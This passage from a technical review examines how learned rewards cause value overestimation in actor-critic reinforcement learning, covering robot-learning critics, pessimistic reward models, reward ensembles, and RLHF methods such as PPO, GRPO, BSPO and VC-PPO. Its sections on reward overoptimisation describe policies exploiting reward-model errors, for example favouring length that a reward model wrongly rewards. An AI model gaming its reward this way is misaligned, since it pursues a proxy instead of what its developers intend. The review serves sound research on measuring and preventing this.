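HIL-SERL's bias was positive on all five tasks, even though it uses the lower of two critics in its targets. PACT's bias was negative on all five. It was closer to zero than HIL-SERL's on Insertion and further from zero on the other four tasks, yet PACT succeeded more often on those four. A test on Insertion suggests that the critic correction, which lowers the targets, helped. After 30 minutes of training, PACT succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 60 per cent without the critic correction and 80 per cent without the extra actor loss.

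The negative bias itself is less informative because Liu and colleagues measured that bias on the same kind of segment for which PACT lowers the targets.

The results also don't show the effect of a learned reward. Both methods receive a reward only at the end of an episode, and Liu and colleagues don't say whether a sensor, a person or a classifier decides that the task has succeeded. *SERL*, HIL-SERL's predecessor, gets its reward from an image classifier, so the reward here may also be learned. But the measured bias wouldn't reflect the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier labelled a failure as a success, the false reward would enter both the critic's targets and the recorded return, and would largely cancel out in the difference between the critic's estimate and that return.

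Two features of the test could distort the measured bias in opposite directions. Selecting poor segments can make an accurate critic appear to overestimate. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 at the last step, γ is 0.98 as in these experiments, and the robot usually needs 40 more steps from some state. The value of that state is about 0.98³⁹ = 0.45. If the robot goes off course and takes 50 steps, the return is only 0.98⁴⁹ = 0.37. An estimate of 0.45 is right on average but appears 0.08 too high in that episode. A difference of this size is within the range of HIL-SERL's measured biases.

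Using only successful episodes with human help has the opposite effect, because it makes the recorded return higher than the robot would earn alone. In the same example, suppose the robot would succeed within 50 steps only half the time without help. Its expected return alone would then be 0.19. A critic's estimate of 0.40 would appear to be 0.03 too high but would actually be 0.21 too high.

### A comparison that could settle the question

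None of these studies trains the same actor-critic algorithm on both a given and a learned reward and reports whether each critic's value estimates are too high or too low. There may be no published experiment that does, although such a result could easily have gone unnoticed in an appendix. The claim that overestimation is worse with a learned reward therefore has theoretical support, but no direct test in control or robotics that clearly isolates the effect.

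The test would require little new setup. In the STAR and Meta-Reward-Net experiments, a script already computes the true reward to answer the comparisons, and both sets of experiments also include SAC trained on that reward. The test could use TD3 to avoid the complication of entropy bonuses.

1. **Put the rewards on one scale.** Researchers train a reward model on clips from an initial exploration phase. On a fixed sample of those clips, they find the constants u and v that bring u + v·r̂ closest to the true reward, and use the result as the learned reward. They have to do this before training the policy. If they matched the scales on the final policy's own behaviour, they could remove the reward error they wanted to measure.
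2. **Train matched agents.** One group of agents learns from the true reward and another from the learned reward, with the same networks, settings and number of steps. A third group learns from a network fitted directly to plentiful true rewards. This group would show whether any difference comes from reward errors or simply from using a smooth network as the reward.
3. **Run the current policies.** At regular intervals, the researchers reset the simulator to states from each agent's replay buffer, run its current policy and record the returns under both rewards.
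4. **Separate the errors.** The researchers use these returns to report critic error and accumulated reward error separately.

The following invented results show why both returns are necessary.

| Agent | Critic's estimate | Learned return | True return | Critic error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given reward | 66 | – | 60 | 6 | – |
| Learned reward, case A | 74 | 68 | 55 | 6 | 13 |
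| Learned reward, case B | 74 | 56 | 55 | 18 | 1 |

Cases A and B look identical if only the estimate and the true return are compared, as in the STAR measurement, because the critic is 19 (35 per cent) too high in both. In case A, the learned reward hasn't made the critic any worse at predicting its training reward, and better labels would help most. In case B, nearly all of the excess is critic error, which more pessimistic targets might reduce.

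The agents would still end up with different policies, and some policies are harder to evaluate than others. To check whether this matters, researchers could freeze policies from each group and train new critics for them under both rewards, using the same data. A frozen actor can't exploit the new critics' errors, so any remaining difference in critic error would come from how hard each reward is to predict. If the learned reward increased critic error only while the actor was training, the likely cause would be the actor's response to the errors.

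Repeating the experiment with one critic and with two would test whether twin critics help less when the reward is learned. Varying the number of labels from 100 to 1,000 would show whether the extra bias shrinks as the reward model improves. Comparing frozen reward models with ones that receive new labels would test how much of that bias the new labels correct.

Bai and colleagues used five runs per group to compare returns, but that would probably be too few to compare bias. If the bias had a standard deviation of 8 across runs, five runs per group would give the difference between group means a standard error of 5.1, slightly more than a true difference of 5. About 20 runs per group would halve the standard error to 2.5.

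On a physical robot, researchers can't reset the world to thousands of stored states, but they could compare the critic's estimate at the start of each episode with the outcome. They would let the trained policy run without human help and have a person judge every outcome, including those the classifier had marked as successes. With 100 episodes and a success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error of that rate would be 5 percentage points, so this test could detect a large bias but not one as small as most of those in the PACT study.

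## Methods that limit the effect of reward error

A pessimistic target helps only where the critics disagree, so it can't remove an error in the reward that all of them learn from. Researchers have therefore also changed the reward model, its training labels, and the way the critic learns from it. Most of their tests measure the final policy's performance, not how far the critic's estimates exceed the true return, so they provide indirect evidence about overestimation.

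### Lower bounds from reward ensembles

Reward models that start from different random weights and train on the same labels tend to agree about behaviour similar to the labelled clips and to differ elsewhere. A lower-bound reward treats this disagreement as a pessimistic target treats disagreement among critics:

r_low = μ − λs

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the models' rewards for a state and action, and λ sets the level of caution. In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested two rewards of this kind on language models: the lowest output in the ensemble, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Both reduced reward overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls.

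In the earlier continuous example, the true value was −½ka², so the best action was 0, and the reward's error was ha. Suppose k = 2 and three reward models have slope errors of 1.5, 2 and −0.5. The average is 1, so an actor that follows the average reward moves to 0.5. But the slope errors have a standard deviation of 1.08, so with λ = 1 the penalty is larger than the average error and the actor stays at 0. If the slope errors are instead 1.3, 1 and 0.7, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is only 0.24. The actor then moves to 0.38, so the penalty removes only about a quarter of the shift away from the best action.

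Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, found that real ensembles often resemble the second case. Their ensembles reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it, because the members tended to make similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately helped more than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) say that ensembles and other pessimistic methods have had only modest success in standard settings.

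### Fine-tuning a reward model to be pessimistic

A single reward model can also become pessimistic if training lowers its output wherever the labels allow. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this for language models, where a whole response earns one reward. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary preference-trained reward model and minimises

(policy's learned reward − reference policy's learned reward) + w × preference loss

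where the reference policy imitates the responses in the dataset and w sets how closely the reward must fit the labels.

1. **Find what the reward model overrates.** A language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the program keeps the one with the highest learned reward.
2. **Lower its advantage.** The program adjusts the reward model to shrink the gap between that response and one from the reference policy, while still fitting the preference labels.
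3. **Repeat, then train the policy.** The highest-rated responses change as the reward model does, so the program samples new ones each time. The final policy trains on the finished reward model.

Suppose the policy always picks a response that has won 8 of 10 comparisons with the reference response. Ordinary training predicts an 80 per cent chance of winning, a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The PET objective is the gap g plus w times the loss on those ten labels. Setting its slope with respect to g to zero gives a predicted probability of 0.8 − 1/(10w). With w = 1, the prediction is 70 per cent, a gap of 0.85. After 80 wins in 100 comparisons, it would be 79 per cent, a gap of 1.32, so the pessimism shrinks as comparisons accumulate. If the response has never been compared, no term in the loss keeps its reward from falling, and training can lower the reward until the policy stops choosing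 that response.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on a standard task of summarising online posts. They used PPO to train policies with and without a penalty on the KL divergence from the reference policy, then had another language model compare the policies' summaries with summaries written by people.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
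|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward led to a very poor policy, while the pessimistic reward led to a good one, even though that policy moved much further from the reference than a KL penalty would normally allow. It beat the usual combination of an ordinary reward and a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points, which is too little to count as an improvement without error bars. PET did better at completing film reviews with a positive sentiment, scoring 98.3 compared with 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. This test is also easier to interpret, because the language model that scored the reviews had also supplied the preference labels, so the score was the true objective.

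Xu and colleagues prove that their policy is nearly as good as any policy of the same type that the dataset covers well, with a shortfall that halves when the number of labels quadruples. The proof assumes that the labels follow the true reward and that the reward model can represent it. It doesn't cover systematic mistakes by labelers, which PET fits like any other data. The guarantee can also be very loose, because the bound contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where R is the largest reward the model can output. This factor is about 14 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

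Pessimism can even push a policy towards unfamiliar responses. Gupta and colleagues study models that predict which of two responses wins without giving either a reward. Their policy maximises its worst-case win rate across all opponents and all such models that fit the labels almost as well as the best one. In one of their examples, the first response always beats the second, and nobody has compared either with a third. If the policy always gives the first response, it might lose every time to an opponent that gives the third, because the data don't rule this out. The policy therefore gives the first and the untested third response half the time each, which guarantees a win rate of at least 25 per cent. Their remedy limits the opponent to responses that the data cover. A pessimistic reward model avoids the problem because it gives the third response a low reward.

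### Smoother rewards

In adversarial imitation learning, the discriminator can memorise the expert's examples and create narrow peaks of reward around them. Blondé and colleagues argue that these peaks are the main source of training problems when the method is off-policy. They add a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss:

λE[(‖∇D(s, a)‖ − κ)²]

A gradient penalty pushes the slope of the discriminator's output D, measured over states and actions together, towards a chosen value κ. It adds λ times the squared difference between the slope and κ to the loss. With κ = 1, a slope of 4 adds 9λ, and a slope of 1.5 adds 0.25λ.

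A limit on the reward's slope mainly reduces narrow errors. If one error raises the reward by 0.5 over a distance of 0.1 and another raises it by 0.5 over a distance of 1, their slopes are about 5 and 0.5. A limit of 1 would cut the narrow error to about 0.1 and leave the broad one unchanged. It would also flatten an equally narrow real feature of the task, such as the exact position at which a peg fits its hole. Scaling down the whole reward does not help, because halving every slope halves both the error and the curvature of the true reward, so the actor still chooses the same action.

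The penalty limits the slope of D, not the slope of the reward. The reward −log(1 − D) changes 1/(1 − D) times as fast as D, so a slope of 1 in D becomes a slope of 2 in the reward at D = 0.5 and 10 at D = 0.9. The reward can therefore still be steep where the discriminator assigns the highest probability to the expert.

Blondé and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with other simple regularisers and found that it worked best. How consistently the discriminator's slope stayed within the limit also strongly predicted the agent's performance. In a larger study of more than 500,000 agents, Orsini and colleagues (2021) found that methods that limit the slope directly were always among the best, though ordinary regularisers could often match them. Blondé and colleagues point out that these regularisers also make a network smoother, if less directly. Weight decay in the last layer, for example,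 limits how fast the output can change. Both studies support some regularisation and differ mainly on whether it has to target the slope.

Smoothing the reward makes the critic smoother only if the environment doesn't amplify small differences too much. The earlier bound on the slope of the values holds only if γC is below 1, where C is the most that one step can multiply a small difference between two situations. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1.05, γC is about 1.04, so there is no finite bound, however smooth the reward. After 50 steps, a small difference could count for seven times as much as at the start, even with discounting. Blondé and colleagues call this growth compounding variations.

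Two ways of rescaling rewards, normalising returns with running statistics and a related method called POP-ART, did not improve performance. Both made it significantly worse on Hopper and Walker2d. One suggested explanation is that the statistics included rewards from outdated discriminators, which slowed the critic's adjustment to the current discriminator.

### A lower discount where values are uncertain

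*OPRIDE* changes the critic's target and leaves the learned reward as it is. It trains two reward models and a separate value function on each, so differences between the reward models lead to differences in value. In each batch, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30 per cent of transitions where the value functions differ most. If the learned reward is 0.5 and the next state's value is 50, this lowers the target from 50 to 35.5.

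The lower discount also makes distant rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away normally keeps 90 per cent of its value. If three of those ten steps have the lower discount, it keeps 32 per cent, and if all ten do, 3 per cent. Both inflated and accurate rewards are therefore much less likely to affect the agent's choices many steps earlier.

This method is pessimistic only when values are positive. If the next state's value is −50, the lower discount raises the target from −49 to −34.5. *OPRIDE* avoids this problem by assuming rewards between 0 and 1, but preference labels alone don't determine which reward counts as zero. The two reward models share all their layers except the last, which saves computation but makes them more likely to share errors that the value functions can't reveal.

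*OPRIDE* tests its method on simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, with ten preference labels per task. On seven tasks, the Preference Transformer, an earlier method without a reward penalty, had an average score of 46. Subtracting a penalty from the reward raised the average only to 47, while lowering the discount instead raised it to 58. Both of these versions chose the clips for labelling at random. The full method also selects which clips to compare, which raised the average to 83.

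The fair comparison between penalising the discount and penalising the reward is 58 to 47, with randomly chosen clips for both. Another table in the paper lists 83 to 47, but only the reward penalty's scores there come from the test with randomly chosen clips, so the larger gap also includes the benefit of better labels.

A method can score well on a fixed dataset without having dealt with reward error. On a pushing task, an agent trained with zero reward for everything scored 57.5, and *OPRIDE* scored 59.1. The reward mattered far more on a sweeping task, where the scores were 29 and 78.5. The paper reports no comparison of estimated values with actual returns, so the discount's effect on overestimation is unknown.

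### Training the critic on whole clips

A preference label depends on the total reward of each clip and doesn't show which steps earned it. The usual critic loss nevertheless makes the critic fit the learned reward at every step. Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, replace it with a loss that compares clips. For any step, the critic implies a reward of

u = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

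because that is the reward that would make its two estimates consistent. The value-alignment loss adds up u over each clip and compares the difference between two clips A and B with the difference in learned reward:

[(Σ u over A − Σ u over B) − (Σ r̂ over A − Σ r̂ over B)]²

Suppose the true rewards in a two-step clip are 1 and 2, but the reward model predicts 3 and 0. The usual loss trains the critic on both errors. The new loss depends only on the total, which is correct, so the critic can learn a different split between the two steps.

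Kang and Oh suggest that this limits the spread of reward errors through bootstrapping, since the loss distributes an error over a whole clip. Suppose two 25-step clips have independent reward errors with a standard deviation of τ at each step, and the critic spreads the resulting error in the difference between the clips evenly over all 50 steps. The standard deviation of the error then falls from τ to 0.14τ at each step, but only from 5τ to 3.5τ for a clip's total. The loss would therefore reduce errors at single steps much more than the total error. If the reward model overrates every step of a clip by the same amount, spreading the error out changes little.

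Kang and Oh replaced the usual loss in IQL, TD3+BC and XQL, another method for fixed datasets, and tested the change on eight MetaWorld tasks with 1,000 labels. Success rates rose substantially for all three methods. The two versions of IQL had the same networks and settings, so the improvement there came from the loss. But Kang and Oh did not measure how reward errors spread, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

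The new loss also makes overestimation harder to measure. Adding 50 to every Q and V adds 0.5 to u at each step when γ = 0.99, and this cancels out between clips of equal length. A critic that is 50 too high everywhere therefore has the same loss as an accurate one. The offset doesn't change which action has the highest estimate, but the gap between actual returns and the estimates of a critic trained with this loss can be arbitrary.

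### Fresh labels on current behaviour

Penalties and smoothing reduce the effect of reward errors, but only new information about the true objective can correct them. Fresh labels on the current policy's behaviour supply this information and restore the corrective feedback that a frozen reward model prevents. They work even on errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble.

The main drawback of collecting preferences during training is the human time it requires. Xu and colleagues note that it lets an agent actively cover good policies but requires new labels for each training run. If a comparison takes five seconds, the 1,400 labels in the *PEBBLE* tests would take a person about two hours, and someone has to be available whenever labels are needed.

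Each additional label also tends to help less. In the continuous example, reward error adds τ²/k to the expected gap, where τ² is the variance of the reward's slope error. If this variance is inversely proportional to the number of relevant labels, going from 100 labels to 200 might cut the gap from 0.5 to 0.25, but halving it again would take another 200. *OPRIDE* reports a similar pattern on a hammering task, where the score rose from 50 with 10 labels to 76 with 20, but only to 80 with 100.

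Choosing comparisons well can make up for a small number of labels. *OPRIDE* looks for pairs of clips where its two value functions disagree about the difference in value. Suppose the first function rates clip A at 60 and clip B at 50, while the second rates them at 40 and 55. A is better by 10 according to the first function and worse by 15 according to the second, so a label would help decide between them. If one function is 20 higher than the other on both clips, they agree about the difference, and a label would not help decide between them. The clips come from a fixed dataset, though, so they may not show what the current policy does.

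Pessimism can also prevent useful new labels. If a penalty keeps the actor from taking an uncertain action, people see no clips of that action and can't correct the reward model if it underrated it. As with critic penalties, the agent can avoid this by collecting clips with a more optimistic policy than the one it finally uses.

### How penalties add up over time

A small reward penalty at each step can greatly lower the value. Subtracting one standard deviation s from the reward at every step lowers the value by s/(1 − γ), or 100s at γ = 0.99. Whether this is too much depends on how strongly reward errors are correlated across steps.

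If the errors are perfectly correlated, a reward that is too high by s now is too high by s at every later step, and the total error has a standard deviation of 100s. The penalty then matches the uncertainty exactly. If the errors are independent, their variances add instead, with weights of 1, γ², γ⁴ and so on. The standard deviation of the total is then

s/√(1 − γ²)

which is only 7.1s at γ = 0.99. The penalty is 14 times too large if it is meant to represent one standard deviation of the total.

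For cases between these extremes, suppose errors k steps apart have a correlation of φᵏ. The standard deviation is then s√[(1 + γφ)/((1 − γ²)(1 − γφ))].

| Correlation between neighbouring steps | Standard deviation of the total error | Total penalty divided by that standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1s | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 12.2s | 8.2 |
| 0.9 | 29.5s | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 70.7s | 1.4 |
| 1 | 100s | 1 |

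Errors also accumulate when behaviour is repetitive. Suppose a running robot goes through the same 20 postures in every stride, and the reward model's errors on these postures are independent, each with standard deviation s. Because every stride repeats these errors, their total has a standard deviation of about 22s, about three times what it would be if each step had a new, independent error.

The correlation between errors at different steps can determine which policy is the better choice. Suppose policy A has a learned reward of 0.60 per step with s = 0.02, and policy B has 0.65 with s = 0.10. Their learned values are 60 and 65, and subtracting s at every step lowers them to 58 and 55, so the agent chooses A. With independent errors, B's lead of 5 is about seven standard deviations, so B is almost certainly better and the penalty has caused a mistake. With perfectly correlated errors,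 there is a 31 per cent chance that B is worse (if the errors are normal and unrelated between the two policies), so a cautious designer might reasonably prefer A.

Adding up each reward model's rewards before comparing the totals avoids the need to guess the correlation. *OPRIDE* does this in effect, because each of its value functions is based on one reward model. Suppose one model's reward is 0.1 higher than the other's at one step, 0.1 lower at the next, and so on. A penalty of one standard deviation per step would lower the value by 5, although separate value functions for the two models would differ by only 0.05.

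### Too little or too much pessimism

A correctly sized penalty can remove overestimation and still harm the policy. In the continuous example, suppose the labels cover the action 0, and the reward's slope error h is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. A method subtracts λ|a| from the reward because the uncertainty grows with distance from the labelled action. The table compares tasks whose best actions are 0 and 1, for k = 2 and a critic with no error of its own. The gap is the penalised estimate minus the true value, and the loss is how far the chosen action falls short of the best one.

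| λ | Best action 0: average gap | Best action 0: average loss | Best action 1: average gap | Best action 1: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.63 |

Up to λ = 1, the penalty reduces the average gap by the same amount in both tasks. It also eliminates the loss when the labelled action is best, but it doubles the loss when another action is best, because it discourages the actor from choosing that action. Measuring overestimation would not distinguish these two outcomes, so the level of pessimism has to be chosen by testing the policy's performance under the true objective.

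*OPRIDE*'s tests show this trade-off. On four tasks, the average score was 71 when the lower discount applied to 10 per cent of transitions, 85 at 30 per cent and 74 at 50 per cent. Changing the lower discount had a similar effect, with scores of 74 at 0.5, 85 at 0.7 and 71 at 0.95. On one task, closing a tap, the score was 73 at the chosen setting and between 55 and 62 at every other. The true peak may be less sharp than these scores suggest, because some of the chosen setting's advantage is probably luck if the researchers picked it from these same runs.

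The right level is even harder to find when a method penalises both the reward and the critic, because the two penalties can count the same disagreement between reward models twice. Suppose one of two reward models is always 0.1 lower than the other, each critic trains on a different model, and both critics' targets use the lower of the two next-state estimates. The lower critic's value then reflects the lower reward at every step, so at γ = 0.99 it is 5 below the value under the average reward. If the method also subtracts the reward models' standard deviation of 0.05 at each step, the value falls by another 5.

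Penalties for different errors can be too large when added together. If the critic's error has a standard deviation of 3, the accumulated reward error has a standard deviation of 4, and the two are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting both standard deviations lowers the value by 7 rather than 5.

Xu and colleagues found that stacking penalties can hurt performance, although their second penalty applied to the policy, not the critic. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8 to 36.0 per cent, which was worse than using the KL penalty with an ordinary reward. In the study of seven robot-arm tasks, results were more mixed when a reward penalty was combined with IQL, which is already conservative because it never evaluates actions outside the dataset. The penalty raised the score from 32 to 53 on picking objects from a bin, but lowered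 it from 58 to 46 on closing a tap.

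## Critics and learned rewards in language-model training

A DDPG or TD3 actor is trained by following the critic's gradient over actions, which leads it to actions the critic overestimates. Language-model training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) has no such gradient. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The critic takes only the state as input and estimates the finished response's reward, so it doesn't rate the possible next tokens.

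One round of PPO works as follows.

1. **Write and score.** The model writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward model or an answer checker scores each finished response.
2. **Compute advantages.** The program estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better things went after that token than the critic expected.
3. **Update the policy.** Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others. The incentive to move a token's probability further stops once it has changed by a set fraction, often 20 per cent.
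4. **Fit the critic** to the results of the same responses.

### What a wrong baseline does

The program subtracts the critic's estimate for the text so far, called the baseline, from the outcome to get the advantage. Suppose the model answers a prompt with response A half the time and response B the other half, and A earns 1 and B earns 0. The correct baseline is 0.5, which gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. If the critic's estimate is 0.3 too high, the advantages become +0.2 and −0.8.

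The average update stays the same. If the probability of A is a sigmoid function of a single parameter θ, a sample of A moves θ in proportion to 0.5 times its advantage, and a sample of B moves it in proportion to −0.5 times its advantage.

| Critic's estimate | Push on θ after A | Push on θ after B | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

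A baseline b changes the expected gradient by −b times the average gradient of log π. That average is zero because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. A wrong baseline therefore adds variance but no bias. This holds exactly only for a gradient step on fresh responses. PPO takes several steps on each batch and limits their size, so a large error can also affect the average update.

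Bias appears when the advantage includes the critic's estimates for later text. PPO usually computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

There is no discount here, as is common for language models, and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the critic's later estimates cancel, so the advantage is the full return minus the baseline. At λ = 0 the advantage depends on the critic's estimate one token later.

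Suppose each response in the example has two tokens, and the first determines which response it is. After the first token, the critic estimates 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, but the true values are 1 and 0. With a baseline of 0.5 and λ = 0, the first token's advantage is +0.1 for A and +0.2 for B, so training favours B, the worse response. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are +0.48 and −0.465, so training favours A.

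Training depends much more on the critic when responses are longer. For the first token of a 100-token response, λ = 0.95 gives the final reward a weight of 0.6 per cent, and about half the weight falls on the critic's estimates for the next 14 tokens. Training therefore still favours tokens that lead to text the critic overrates. This effect is weaker than in the original mechanism because training can reinforce only tokens that the model has sampled, and the critic soon trains on the scores of those same responses.

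### Removing the critic

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, so their advantages, before any rescaling, are +0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3.

GRPO has no value estimate, so it cannot have critic overestimation, but it still exploits errors in the reward model. If the reward model overrates the fourth response by 1, that response's reward is 1.2 and the group's average is 0.75. Its advantage is then +0.45, the highest of the four, and training makes the worst response more likely. Overrating all four responses by 1 would leave their advantages unchanged, because the average would also rise by 1.

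A critic's estimate can differ from the true return because of errors in the critic and errors in the reward model. GRPO removes the critic's errors but keeps the reward model's. Reward overoptimisation can therefore occur without a critic, and it can even occur without training. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which can favour responses whose quality the reward model overestimates.

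### The scaling law for reward overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for both best-of-n and PPO. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective, because human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 per cent of those labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

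The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Measured from its starting level, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for PPO

where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a value of α²/(4β). Halving β doubles the peak score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. For PPO the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

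Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores fell more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

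Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average on the proxy then scores 1 above average on the gold model, on average. The proxy overstates the gain, but a higher proxy score still predicts a higher gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length after it stops helping.

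A penalty on KL divergence didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated, but didn't test, how much fresh labels might help. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, the gold score rises by βd log k under the formula for PPO. With β = 0.2, d = 5 and four rounds, the gain is 1.4.

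The proxy and gold models both score finished responses, so the gap between their scores contains no critic error. The experiment therefore measures reward error under optimisation and does not show whether the PPO critic's estimates were too high. The gold model is also a substitute for human judgement, so the gap excludes any difference between gold scores and human judgements.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the law to methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score and found that the PPO formula fitted them with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for response length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

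The pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues produced a good policy with a high KL divergence from the responses in the dataset, so moving far from them is not harmful in itself. The policy's quality depends on how well the reward model judges the responses it moves to. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore addresses how the permitted divergence should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

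### Lower values for unfamiliar text

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the critic to keep the policy near the reward model's training data. Its method, BSPO, recognises unfamiliar text by giving the reward model a second output, which is trained on the responses in the preference data to predict the next token. BSPO counts a token as unsupported if this output gives it a probability below 0.0001.

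The critic's training target is the usual one after a supported token and a fixed low value, −15 in the experiments, after an unsupported one. Dai and colleagues prove that if a policy generates only supported tokens, the penalty does not change the values of those tokens. Reward ensembles, in contrast, can also lower the reward for familiar responses.

This penalty works because PPO's advantages are bootstrapped. At λ = 0.95, replacing an estimate of 0.5 with −15 lowers the previous token's advantage by 0.05 × 15.5 = 0.78. At λ = 1, the estimate would be only a baseline, and lowering it would not change the average update.

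The main experiments followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters relabelled 30,000 preference pairs, and three proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters were trained on those pairs. A 7-billion-parameter language model was then trained against each proxy. With BSPO, the gold reward kept rising along with the proxy reward. Most of the five comparison methods, which included PPO with a KL penalty and two kinds of reward ensemble, overoptimised.

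To test their measure of unfamiliarity, Dai and colleagues compared responses from PPO training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. When the responses contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better in 75.9 per cent of cases. When they contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1 per cent; guessing would give 50 per cent. The gap was smaller in two repeat runs, at 9 and 16 percentage points. Unsupported tokens also became much more common as ordinary methods began to overoptimise.

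Another test replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives Elo scores, on which the initial model had 1,178.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| PPO with the lowest reward in an ensemble | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | 1,225 | 1,254 |

The final BSPO model won 63 per cent of comparisons with the final PPO model and 57 per cent with the ensemble version. PPO's decline was small, since its later version won 47 per cent of comparisons with the earlier one. This test also did not include PPO with a KL penalty, the most common safeguard.

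BSPO doesn't correct errors on familiar text, where the proxy still disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time. It also tests one token at a time, so it can miss a response that is strange as a whole if each token is plausible after the ones before it. Dai and colleagues describe the problem as overestimation in the value function, but their main results compare proxy and gold rewards. These results support the claim that BSPO limits reward overoptimisation more directly than they support any claim about critic error.

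### When the critic is too low

For mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer, so there is no learned reward to exploit, but the critic can still fail. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason at length before answering. With ordinary PPO, its responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

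Yuan and colleagues traced part of the problem to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates therefore start too low and rise as the response gets longer, even when the expected reward stays the same. If they rise by 0.01 per token and λ = 0.95, a token far from the end gains 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2 in advantage, but one with five steps left gains only 0.045. They argue that this made the model favour early tokens and stop sooner. A learned reward model can thus harm training through the critic even when a fixed program computes the reward.

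The critic's own target was another weakness. With λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no direct influence on the target for text hundreds of tokens earlier, and the critic mostly learns from its own estimates. Their method, VC-PPO, makes two changes:

- **Pretraining the critic.** Before the policy changes, the critic trains on full returns from the initial model's responses.
- **Separate settings for λ.** The critic uses λ = 1, so its target is simply the final reward. The policy keeps a value below 1 to reduce variance.

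On AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, PPO solved 5.6 per cent of problems, GRPO, which has no critic, solved 35.8 per cent, and VC-PPO solved 41.9 per cent, all with the same limit on text length. An accurate critic can therefore be better than none. *VAPO* (2025), a later method for long reasoning, keeps both of VC-PPO's changes.

VC-PPO's best result used λ = 0.99 for the policy. With λ = 1, accuracy fell to 29.4 per cent, so some bias was worth accepting for less variance. Yuan and colleagues claim that taking values from a differently trained critic adds no bias to the policy's gradient. This is true of the subtracted baseline, but when λ is below 1 the advantage also includes the critic's estimates for later text, and errors in those estimates can push the policy towards the wrong response, as in the two-token example.

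### Critics that classify instead of regress

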